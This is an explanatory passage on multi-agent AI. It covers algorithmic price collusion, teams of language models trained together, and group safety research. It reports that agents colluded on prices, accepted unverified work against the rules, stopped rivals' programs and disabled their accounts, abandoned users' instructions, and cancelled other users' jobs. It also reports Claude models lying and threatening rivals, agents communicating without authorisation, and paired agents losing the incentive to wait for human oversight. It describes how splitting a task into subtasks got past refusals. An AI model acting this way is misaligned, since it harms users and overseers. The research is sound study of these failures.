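Q-learning can take such a punishment into account because the value of a price includes the value of the state it leads to. Suppose an agent earns 0.32 per period and has a discount factor of 0.95. Keeping its price is worth 0.32 / 0.05 = 6.4. If a price cut adds 0.08 to this period's profit, the cut is worthwhile only if it lowers the value of the next state by less than 0.08 / 0.95 ≈ 0.084. A two-period price war with a profit of 0.27 per period lowers that value by about 0.098, so the agent does better by keeping its price high.

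Permanent retaliation never appeared in these experiments, since random exploration would have triggered it sooner or later.

Two controls suggest that the agents were colluding. Agents with no memory of past prices, which can't punish a price cut, priced almost competitively. When the discount factor was 0.35, just below the roughly 0.4 needed for permanent retaliation to sustain monopoly prices, the profit gain fell to 16%. The spacing of the 15 available prices could account for up to 12 percentage points of that gain.

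No theorem guarantees that Q-learners will collude. The naive learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma could also remember the last round, but they learned to defect. Calvano and colleagues showed by simulation that collusion can happen, and often does in their market, but they could not derive when to expect it.

### German petrol stations

Germany has required petrol stations to report every price change in real time since 2013, so rivals and researchers can follow prices closely. Pricing software that learns from data became widely available there in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used this market for the first field study of how such software affects competition.

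The stations don't disclose whether they use the software, so the researchers had to infer it, using a method that Clark and Ershov (2023) describe in an article also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The researchers looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two of these four measures fell within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

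Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a well-run station might both buy the software and earn more. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects adoption but should not affect a station's profits in any other way. They chose the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software, because a brand's headquarters often helps its stations pay for new technology. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%.

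Margins did not rise at stations without a local competitor, as they should have if the software had merely predicted demand better. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. In markets where every station had adopted it, stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut at once, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

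In the 2021 working paper version of Assad and colleagues' study, margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted algorithmic pricing, a delay consistent with learning.

However, the evidence is indirect. A brand that bought the software may have changed its pricing in other ways at the same time, which would undermine the instrument. The researchers also couldn't see whether competing stations used the same supplier. If they did, the shared software could have coordinated their prices without either station learning to punish the other. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the firms.

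### Objections to the Q-learning results

Critics point out that Q-learners take far too long to train in a real market. Training takes an average of 850,000 periods in a typical setting, which is about 19 months at one price per minute and about eight years at one every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that, long before training ends, profits rise above what random exploration would produce. Firms could also train their agents in simulation first, but when the researchers paired trained agents with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original training time.

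The results also depend on the market:

| Change to the market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 60% |

With random entry, punishments became mild and a sizeable share of price cuts were profitable. Calvano and colleagues tested these complications one at a time, but a real market may combine several of them, and its sellers may use different algorithms. Their results therefore show that collusion is possible, but not how common it is.

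A more basic objection is that apparent collusion may be a failure to explore. In an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), Q-learners that chose quantities also kept prices high. The effect was even larger when they had no memory and ignored the future, so punishment can't explain it. Sellers can also misjudge demand. If two of them happen to raise their prices together, each loses few customers and may conclude that customers don't mind high prices. A better algorithm would soon undercut such sellers.

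Calvano and colleagues checked for this by computing each trained agent's best response to its rival. In the main experiment, both agents played best responses in about half the runs, and on average agents fell only 0.2% short of the best possible return. A smarter competitor could therefore gain almost nothing by undercutting them.

Customers pay the same high price whether it comes from threats or from mistakes. Punishment may not be necessary for high prices to last. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes two pricing strategies that a test for punishment alone would miss. They contain no explicit threats but still lead to near-monopoly prices, and neither seller gains by switching to another strategy.

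### Language models as sellers

Language models can arrive at high prices without a long training period in the market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested them in much the same market as Calvano's Q-learners. Each model received all past prices and its own sales, along with instructions to maximise long-run profit. The instructions didn't mention collusion or retaliation, or that the competitor was also a machine. The models quickly reached prices well above the competitive level, and an August 2026 revision of the paper reports the same result with GPT-5.2.

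Small differences in the wording of the instructions had a large effect. One version repeated that the model should focus on long-run profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could sell more units. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to the monopoly level.

Models with the first version also wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound a simulation and replaced the model's latest reasoning with a passage, taken from another run, that warned against price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices. This is stronger evidence that the reasoning affects prices than a correlation would be, but it doesn't explain where the models' aversion to price wars comes from.

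A small later test suggests that language models may also charge high prices because they start high, not because they learn to collude. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) ran five such markets with GPT-6-Luna and the prompts of Fish and colleagues. In three of them, both sellers settled near the monopoly price within 13 to 23 periods, and in the other two they stayed above it. New sellers opened near the highest price they had been shown. When Cahyono replaced one seller in each of the three colluding markets, collusion mostly broke down because prices rose.

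Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight agents, each maximising its own profit and buying at the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, one warned in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic then removed all direct communication, but the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

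Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, because sellers with equal costs would also charge equal prices under perfect competition. Anthropic attributes the behaviour partly to similarity, since copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. Such agents may arrive at the same high price without communicating or punishing each other.

### When the incentive stops or a partner leaves

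Cahyono's main experiment tests whether collusion between language models lasts once it has formed. In it, two agents check each other's work on computer code. Cahyono did not use the pricing markets for this test because new sellers there had no habit of competing to return to.

The rules allow an agent to accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log of that work. But the logs are thousands of characters long and messages are limited to 200, so agents can't share a complete log and the rules require them to reject. Agents earn points when a verdict matches whether the work was right, and accepting usually earns those points. Collusion here means that both agents accept despite the rules. New agents begin by rejecting, and pairs that never received rewards never colluded.

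Cahyono saved 15 histories for each of three models at the point where a pair had colluded twice, then continued each history under different conditions. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards continue | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stop, and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
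| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, rewards stop | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, rewards continue | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Past messages deleted, rewards stop | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| All memory deleted, rewards stop | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros after a replacement occurred only because the new agent refused. The remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts, respectively. As the rewards continued, the new agent learned to accept it too. GPT-6-Luna pairs with one experienced agent colluded two more times within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, it was 13 of 15 compared with 4 of 15. New DeepSeek pairs always colluded again within five episodes, so an experienced partner couldn't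 increase the rate.

Replacing the agent with a different model did not solve the problem either. Collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 such runs.

In a smaller test with five histories, GPT-6-Luna agents could remember only their last five episodes. After the rewards stopped, collusion faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. These agents apparently kept colluding because they remembered being rewarded for it, and memories of more recent, unrewarded collusion weren't enough to sustain it.

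This is a mild form of collusion, because the agents had a rule they could not satisfy and the work they accepted was usually correct. In another test, GPT-6-Luna agents never lied to an auditor to protect a partner, and they accepted work that the partner had admitted might be wrong in only 2 of 27 cases. Cahyono selected pairs that had begun colluding within ten episodes, which may overstate how persistent collusion is. The rates may not carry over to price-fixing, where the agents would have a stronger reason to keep colluding.

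### What each remedy changes

Deleting all memory reliably prevented collusion in Cahyono's experiment, and Calvano's Q-learners couldn't collude without memory. In a market, however, public records can replace an agent's own memory. In Cahyono's simulated auction, sellers whose memory had just been wiped read the record of past trades and matched the last price. A regulator would have to restrict what sellers can see as well as what they store, but hiding prices from sellers may also hide them from customers.

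Replacing one seller is less effective against collusion. It disrupts Q-learners until they adapt to the new seller, while a language model can keep behaving as it did before. Both kinds of agent can collude again if the incentive remains.

Changing the incentive is hard in a market, because the incentive is profit. Cahyono's results also suggest that penalties may work poorly once agents are colluding, especially if the agents don't know what the penalty is for. Removing the original reason to break the rule worked best. When Cahyono let the agents send complete logs, the previously colluding agents accepted planted faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. Sellers face no comparable technical obstacle that a regulator could remove.

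Regulators and online marketplaces can change the rules sellers compete under. For example, a marketplace can show cheaper sellers to more customers, so that a price cut earns more before rivals respond. In simulations with Q-learners, such rules can benefit customers, but simple versions may be too weak to prevent collusion if the agents value future profits highly.

Since April 2026, German petrol stations may raise prices only once a day, at noon (Radio Hamburg, *Hamburger Kartellbehörde prüft Verstöße gegen 12-Uhr-Regel*). According to Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*, the government's first evaluation found that prices had become steadier over the day but probably not lower. The rule was not designed to stop algorithmic collusion, and Radio Hamburg reports many suspected breaches, so this is not a clean test of whether such a rule can prevent it. The rule also lets stations match a rival's price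 cut immediately, as Assad and colleagues observed where all stations used pricing software.

### Competition law without an agreement

Competition authorities usually look for communication between sellers, because high prices alone don't prove collusion. Calvano's Q-learners never communicated, and their owners would have programmed them only to maximise profit. Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm that adopts such software on its own would not break competition law in most jurisdictions, even if tacit collusion results.

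Anthropic's experiment shows that the channel agents use to coordinate prices can affect whether they leave evidence of collusion. When agents agree on minimum prices in private messages, they leave the kind of evidence that authorities look for, even though no person decided to fix prices. Customers may pay just as much when agents match prices on a public board, which leaves no such evidence.

Officials have begun to reject ignorance of pricing software as an excuse. In 2026 remarks quoted by Fish and colleagues, Daniel Glad, a senior criminal antitrust official at the US Justice Department, said that "'The model did it' is not compliance" and that a company needs someone who understands its pricing technology. Such statements put pressure on firms to examine their software, but they don't turn tacit collusion into an illegal agreement.

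One alternative is to regulate how algorithms respond to competitors. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain a suspect algorithm and test it in a simulation of its market, which they cannot do with a human manager. Clark and Ershov also propose testing algorithms, but before firms use them, and flagging any that punish price cuts to keep prices high. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested in 2018 that if evidence of algorithmic collusion grew, the law could require firms accused of anticompetitive conduct to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to it, and could extend liability to software suppliers.

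Such tests work better for a Q-learner whose policy is fixed than for a language model. Changing a few words in a language model's instructions can raise the prices it sets, so a test would have to cover the firm's actual instructions and the agent's stored history, and be repeated whenever either changed. A rule against punishing price cuts could also prohibit ordinary competition, since a seller that lowers its price after a rival does may be trying to keep its customers.

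## Teams of language models trained together

Unlike the models that set prices in the collusion experiments, some language models now train together as teams, such as a lead agent that splits up a task and sub-agents that do the parts. These teams have the same credit-assignment problem as the gathering robots, except that a single action can be a page of text.

### A team of models as a Dec-POMDP

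Suppose one agent writes a program and another writes tests for it. The state consists of the files and everything the two agents have read and written. An agent's observation is the text that has just entered its context window (the text a model can read at one time), such as a message from its partner or the output of a tool. Its history hᵢ is the whole context so far. An action is one message or tool call, and the team receives a reward of 1 if the finished program works. Because the agents share this reward, they face a Dec-POMDP. If they worked for users with different goals, they would face a POSG.

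In *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization*, Qiu, Xu and Yue (2025) use this formulation for teams that write and code together. They train the team with CTDE, using a shared reward that balances the quality of the work against speed and coordination overhead.

The number of possible actions rules out some older algorithms. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible messages of 200 tokens. QMIX needs a utility for every available action, so it can't treat whole messages as actions. Policy gradient methods need only the messages the model wrote.

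Often one model plays every role, and each copy's instructions tell it which role it has. If θ stands for the shared weights and Aᵢ for agent i's advantage, the policy gradient adds up the contributions of all the roles:

∇J(θ) ∝ Σ E{ Aᵢ ∇ log π(aᵢ | hᵢ; θ) }

Because the sum runs over agents i, training the model as a tester can also change how it writes programs. This speeds up learning when the roles need similar skills, as it did for Sunehag's agents in the narrow corridor.

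Shared weights also restrict the joint policy, because copies with identical contexts have identical action probabilities. Suppose two copies each choose one of two files to edit, and the team scores only if they choose different files. If each picks the first file with probability p, they succeed with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5. If their instructions gave them different role labels, they could succeed every time.

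### Group-relative training

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), now a common way to train language models, replaces PPO's critic with a comparison between several attempts at the same task. If G attempts earn rewards r₁ to r_G, attempt k has the advantage

Aₖ = (rₖ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

*DecArena* (2026), a benchmark for decentralised teams, applies GRPO to complete team episodes. It starts from a model that has already learned from example solutions, then runs 20 rounds of training:

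1. For each task, the current model plays eight complete episodes, acting as every member of the team.
2. The algorithm scores each episode and compares it with the other seven.
3. It raises the probability of every action in the better episodes and lowers the probability of every action in the worse ones.
4. A small penalty discourages the model from moving far from a reference policy.

If two of the eight episodes succeed and earn 1 each, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every action then has an advantage of 1.73 if its episode succeeded and −0.58 if it failed. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the advantages are all 0 and the model learns nothing from that task.

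This divides credit crudely, since an agent that wrote only "looks good to me" in a successful episode gets the same 1.73 as the agent that solved the problem. As with the gathering robots, such errors average out over many attempts, but more slowly in larger teams.

Rewarding efficiency can teach a team to give up on hard tasks. Suppose a team gets 1 for success and loses 0.01 for each message. On a task that is too hard for the team, an attempt that uses 40 messages scores −0.4, while giving up at once scores 0. GRPO then reinforces giving up because it has the highest score in the group of attempts. *DecArena* uses a "success-gated" reward to reduce this kind of gaming. If efficiency counts only when the team succeeds, both failed attempts score the same.

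### Credit for each turn

Comparing whole episodes is also a problem because, by the second turn, the two agents in different episodes are no longer answering the same prompt. A careless revision of a nearly correct program may pass the tests 90% of the time, while a careful revision of a hopeless one may pass only 10% of the time. Ranking the revisions by their results would therefore mostly reflect the quality of the programs from the first turn.

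AT-GRPO, the method in *Stronger-MAS* (2025), compares only replies that the same agent could have given at the same moment:

1. At each turn, every agent writes K alternative replies from the current state.
2. The environment gives each reply a team reward and a local reward, which measures how well the agent did its own part of the task.
3. The algorithm combines the two rewards and computes advantages within the group of K replies.
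4. It updates the model towards the better replies in each group.

Suppose four revisions of one draft earn combined rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 1. The third revision has an advantage of −1.73 and the others 0.58. The quality of the draft can't explain the difference because all four revisions started from it. COMA's counterfactual baseline works on the same principle, but AT-GRPO gets its average by sampling, so it doesn't need a critic.

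The method bases a reply's reward on the turn in which the agent wrote it, so a clarifying question that only helps two turns later may get too little credit. The local rewards also give the agents partly different goals. If a tester's local reward counted the faults it reported, the tester could earn more reward by writing tests that reject correct programs.

Developers also have to choose which agents learn at the same time. *Mixture-of-Minds* (2025) uses a team of agents to answer questions about tables and trains them one after another. The planner learns first, while the coder and the answerer stay fixed. The coder then learns with the trained planner, and the answerer learns last. No agent must adapt to a partner that is still changing, but the planner never adjusts to the improved coder. As with Nair's algorithm for the tiger problem, taking turns can therefore end at a suboptimal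 joint policy.

*Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025) trains a main agent and a sub-agent together on research questions. Averaged over three runs, this scored higher on all three test sets than training only the main agent. Some of the gain may come from having a better sub-agent rather than from training the two together.

*Training Language Models to Cooperate with Inference-Time Controllers* (2026) reports that GRPO training often becomes unstable after a moderate number of steps when a task takes several turns and the reward comes only at the end. This happened whether the model trained with one partner program or several, so changing partners were not the only cause. *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that work on multi-agent GRPO has rarely addressed robustness.

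### Is a team better than one agent?

A fair test of team training would compare the team with a single agent that had the same amount of training and could write as much text. Comparisons between existing models suggest that the single agent would be hard to beat. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Lin (2026) tested six multi-agent workflows and a single agent on ten benchmarks, giving them all the same tools and using the older model GPT-4.1. Five workflows scored 2.6 to 11.3 points below the single agent and used more resources. The sixth scored too close to the single agent to tell which was better.

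The doubt remains with newer models. In Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), teams of GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5 cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents on a coding benchmark. The difference in score was statistically significant in only one of four comparisons, and the extra money could instead be spent on raising a single agent's reasoning effort.

Teams do better when the work splits easily. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws and share what they learned on a forum. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the team's finds were outside the directories the separate agents had been told to search. Within those directories, the two approaches were about equally efficient. The two approaches found only 12 flaws in common, so running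 both was worthwhile.

Building a game together was harder, because the agents depended on each other's code. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of contributions that made it into the final program fell as the team grew from 10 to 80 agents. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided this drop mostly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their work, and the games were poor in every case.

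### How the reward divides the team

How a developer divides the reward determines which behaviour training reinforces. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, compares fully cooperative, relative-performance and competitive training.

Suppose three agents fix bugs. One of them can give up a fix of its own so that a colleague makes three more, or it can take the credit for a fix that a colleague made. Its reward then changes as follows:

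| Training | Agent's reward | Helps a colleague | Takes a colleague's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully cooperative | All fixes by the team | +2 | 0 |
| Relative performance | Fixes credited to it, minus the other two agents' average | −2.5 | +1.5 |
| Competitive | A bounty for each fix credited to it | −1 | +1 |

Cooperative training rewards agents for helping and gives them no reason to steal credit. Anderson worries that agents may learn to drop their assigned task whenever a group wants something else, which would make large-scale collusion easier. If agents have limited tokens or turns, training also favours compressed messages that people may not be able to read.

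In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says it believes that multi-agent training generalised to unauthorised communication between agents that should have worked in isolation. It also reports that serious cases became more frequent during one training run. Anderson considers OpenAI's explanation less worrying than the alternative, that agents discover coordination as a general strategy for earning reward. Claude agents have also coordinated without permission, so it would help to know whether Anthropic used similar training.

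Agents trained on relative performance can gain by exaggerating their own contributions or by hiding their work so that others cannot build on it. Anderson gives the example of automated research in which every agent sees the others' contributions and training reinforces whichever agent contributed most. Agents in that setting may learn to obscure what they have done. Anderson cites no experiment that tests this prediction, which concerns a kind of training that developers might adopt.

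Competitive training rewards whatever beats the other agents, which can include deception and threats. It may also make agents resist changes to their goals, and an agent that rivals can't talk out of its plan may be harder for its owner to correct.

Using a second model to grade the agents and penalise bad behaviour may not solve any of these problems. As long as the behaviour raises the reward, training will also favour versions of it that the grader doesn't detect.

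### Vending-Bench Arena

The clearest evidence about competitive training comes from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs in which models run rival vending-machine businesses. According to Anderson, Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training on business tasks and to training meant to make the models resist hostile agents. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.8 without either, and Anderson reports that the behaviour disappeared.

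Removing a suspected cause is a better test than looking for correlations, but Opus 4.8 may have differed from earlier models in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the omitted training. Cartels are the least likely of these behaviours to have disappeared completely, because the language models in the pricing experiments set high prices without being told to collude.

Without such training, agents may be easier for rivals to exploit because they haven't learned to resist manipulation. A developer may therefore have to accept some loss of performance or find a way to teach resistance without teaching aggression.

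### Copies that make the same choice

Groups of models can also fail without being trained together. In August 2026, Anthropic ran several experiments that put existing models into groups. Earlier training may have contributed to the results, but the experiments show the effects of deploying the models together.

In an early version of the game-building task, 30 agents built on the same model started at the same time. Each had to name a branch (a separate copy of the code to work on), and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop", so the agents used at most 13 different names. If they had picked at random from a list of 30 names, they would have used about 19 on average.

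This is the file-choosing problem on a larger scale, since the agents had the same weights and almost the same context. Similar agents tend to make the same choice, which helps two drivers who need to keep to the same side of the road but hurts agents that need to spread out.

The effects can be much worse than a duplicated name. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. A test with one agent would not reveal this problem, because one agent's requests wouldn't overload the system.

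Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, since they will have different histories and come from different developers. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) shows that interaction can also change models' biases. Playing a simple coordination game together could amplify a model's bias, reverse its preference or create a bias that individual models lacked. The effect did not grow steadily with group size, so a test with five agents may not predict what fifty will do.

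### Facts that never reach the group

Another experiment by Anthropic tested whether agents can pool what they know. Four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all had favoured the worse option, and the facts that favoured the better one were split among them.

For example, all four agents might know the same three points in favour of candidate A, while each also knows a different point in favour of candidate B. Each agent sees three points for A and one for B, but together they have four points for B, so B is the better choice. To choose B, the agents have to share their private points and let them outweigh the apparent consensus for A.

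Over 400 episodes per model, most agents in a group chose the better option in about 85% of episodes for Claude Mythos 5 and 17–36% for the other models. Four agents voting by coin toss would give the better option at least three votes 31% of the time, so for most models discussion helped little or made the outcome worse. Single agents that had all the facts were right nearly 100% of the time.

Most of the groups failed even though their agents, unlike the tiger agents, could communicate. Each model would have scored nearly perfectly on single-agent tests.

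Making agents trust each other more would help them accept an unusual report from a colleague who has the decisive fact, but it would also make them easier to deceive. In a related test, an agent relied on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of two Sonnet models fell to 0.62, while that of Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85.

### Agents with incompatible instructions

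Anthropic also gave three copies of a model tasks that could not all succeed. Each copy had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language, and none knew about the others at first. Each task was ordinary on its own, but the agents' users had accidentally put them in conflict by assigning all three.

All the models tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They stopped each other's programs, disabled each other's accounts and disguised their own code. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model and classified the endings as force, passivity (all but one agent gave up), truce, or no settlement. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours, and 98% of all Mythos 5 episodes ended in a truce.

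Agents that reach a truce may have behaved badly before it. In some Mythos runs, one agent locked the others out and later reversed this. The terms of a truce can also be questionable. Several groups of Mythos 5 agents agreed to keep whichever version performed best, and in one case the agent writing in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. The losers then abandoned their users' instructions, though no user had approved the deal. In many other truces, the agents cleaned up the damage and asked a person to decide.

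### One agent for each user

Agents serving different users can get in each other's way even when the users' goals are compatible. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single coordinator that served all the users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. They tested five recent models in 77 scenarios. The table shows average results as a percentage of the best possible outcome or, for the clinic, as the percentage of patients handled successfully. The agents in these teams could message each other.

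| Task | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Booking urgent patients at a clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In a fourth task, personal assistants arranged a group order or trip, and one user made a special request. Coordinators fulfilled that request about twice as often as teams did.

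In the budget task, agents became less active as the team grew. In teams of four Sonnet 5 agents, 66% acted at least once, or between two and three agents per episode. In teams of 16, only 10% did, or fewer than two. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. This resembles the lazy-agent problem but must have a different cause, because Paliskara and colleagues did not train the agents on a shared reward. The larger teams also had different scenarios, so group size may not explain the whole drop.

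GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without permission 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per episode, and Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with this interference usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without it. If the interference caused the higher scores, training on the group's total score would reinforce it, even though each affected user would have reason to complain.

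Some of the failures occurred because agents lacked information. In the group orders, the special request was almost always sent to the agent that placed the order, but it was in that agent's context before the order in only 47–67% of cases. An unread message isn't part of an agent's history, so it can't affect what the agent does. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes and blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams fulfilled 73% of the requests, compared with 46% in a plain rerun. Letting only a lead agent place the order hardly helped.

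At the clinic, agents often didn't use information they had. Some patients' details arrived over several calls. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed to book one of these patients in time, one agent eventually had all the relevant facts. Telling every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on what other callers reported, and book before ending the call raised the teams' success rate from 71% to 95%. A coordinator without those instructions reached 84%.

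For the computing budget, the best remedy was to add an agent that had no user and ranked the jobs by value. Teams with such a leader outperformed the coordinator when there were four or eight users. But separate users who share a system may have nobody who can appoint a leader.

### Safe alone, unsafe together

Safety behaviour can also weaken in a group. *Aligning AI Teams* (Jones, 2026) compared single agents with teams on ten consulting proposals and two software projects, one of which was a system for prioritising patients with suspected sepsis. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole system was safe. When they found a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as somebody else's job. The gap between single agents and teams was not consistently smaller for more capable models. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest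 on another.

Having agents criticise each other's work or talk in a group chat didn't reliably help. Two other changes brought teams back to the level of single agents: making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, and having a coordinator publish a document of safety requirements.

People can also exploit this weakness. Anderson describes a hacking group that divided an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. An agent that would refuse the whole task may accept each part, because its observations don't reveal the whole task.

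The problem can arise even without hidden information or careless agents. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) studied corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people oversee it and switch it off. In their model, an agent can act at once, wait for a human's decision or switch itself off. It is corrigible if waiting is at least as good as either alternative. The human knows the true value of the action but sometimes decides badly.

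Suppose the agent's estimate of that value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let β measure how erratic the human is. Agrawal and colleagues proved that a lone agent is corrigible exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

An agent can learn a lot from the human's decision when it is very uncertain, but it prefers to decide for itself when it is confident or considers the human unreliable.

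Now let two agents each control one advertising campaign, overseen by the same manager, with σ = β = 1. Each expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. Since 0.48 is below the limit of 0.5, each would wait if it were alone. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. These are the payoffs the two agents expect:

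| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both wait, agent 1 can raise its payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by acting. Agent 2 can then raise its own from 0.03 to 0.10 by acting too. Neither can then do better by changing its choice alone, so both agents acting is the only equilibrium without randomised policies. An agent that waits risks having the manager run only the other campaign. When both act to prevent this, each gets less than its expected payoff from both waiting.

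Agents that are corrigible alone stay corrigible together if the two actions together are worth the sum of their separate values. In general, whether an agent stays corrigible depends on how much value its action adds once the other agent has acted. For agent 1, this added value is 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns, so its expected value is 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384. Its variance is only 0.32, which sets the limit at 0.16. The expected value is above that limit, so agent 1 no longer has an incentive to wait.

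An earlier version of the paper gives an example in which two nations' cyber-defence systems each choose to wait or act. Each system receives a payoff of 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. Both outcomes are equilibria, as in the stag hunt. Waiting is the better choice for a system if it estimates the probability that the other will wait at above 1/3, so the outcome depends on the systems' predictions of each other's behaviour.

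The agents in these models choose simultaneously, can't communicate, have fixed beliefs and don't learn. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that communication could help agents agree to wait, but an agent might promise to wait and then act anyway.

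## Safety constraints and tests for groups of agents

Agents trained only to maximise reward will ignore any harm that the reward leaves out. A designer can subtract a penalty for each collision or data leak, but has to guess its size. If it is too small, the agents keep colliding, and if it is too large, they may stop moving. A constrained Markov game avoids the guess by keeping the reward and adding a cost function with a limit. The agents then have to

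maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the joint policy's expected return, C(π) its expected total cost and d the limit. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, studied games in which the agents share a reward but each has its own costs and limits.

The limit applies to an average, so with d = 0.1 collisions per episode, a team may have one collision every ten episodes or a pile-up of ten collisions every hundred. A designer who wants to limit pile-ups in particular has to define a separate cost for them.

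### A penalty that adjusts itself

The Lagrangian method learns the size of the penalty. The agents maximise

J(π) − λ ( C(π) − d )

and after each policy update the algorithm changes the multiplier λ:

λ ← max( 0, λ + η ( C(π) − d ) )

The penalty rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

Suppose two warehouse robots can drive fast, for a return of 10 and an average of 0.3 collisions per episode, or slowly, for a return of 9 and no collisions. The limit is 0.1, η is 0.5 and λ starts at 0. Each update with fast driving raises λ by 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.1. Fast driving remains the better choice until 0.3λ exceeds 1, so the robots break the limit for 34 updates. They then repeat a cycle of two updates driving slowly and one driving fast. Over each cycle they average exactly 0.1 collisions per episode, but the final policy averages either 0 or 0.3, depending on when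 training stops.

### MACPO

Multi-agent constrained policy optimisation (MACPO), one of two algorithms from Gu and colleagues, is meant to keep the agents within their limits during training as well. It repeats these steps:

1. It estimates how much each action would change the team's reward and each agent's costs, compared with the current policies.
2. It puts the agents in a random order.
3. The first agent picks the policy that most improves the team's reward, choosing only among policies that are close to its old one and have a predicted cost within its limit.
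4. Each later agent does the same. It takes the earlier agents' new policies into account, and leaves a margin for the effect of their changes on its own costs.

The margin comes from a bound on each agent's new cost:

new cost ≤ old cost + predicted change + ν × (sum of all agents' policy changes)

The policy changes are KL distances, measured at the state where each policy changes most. The factor ν is 4γA/(1 − γ)², where A is the largest cost advantage of any action. Gu and colleagues proved that with exact updates the team's reward never falls and every policy stays within the limits, provided the first policy does.

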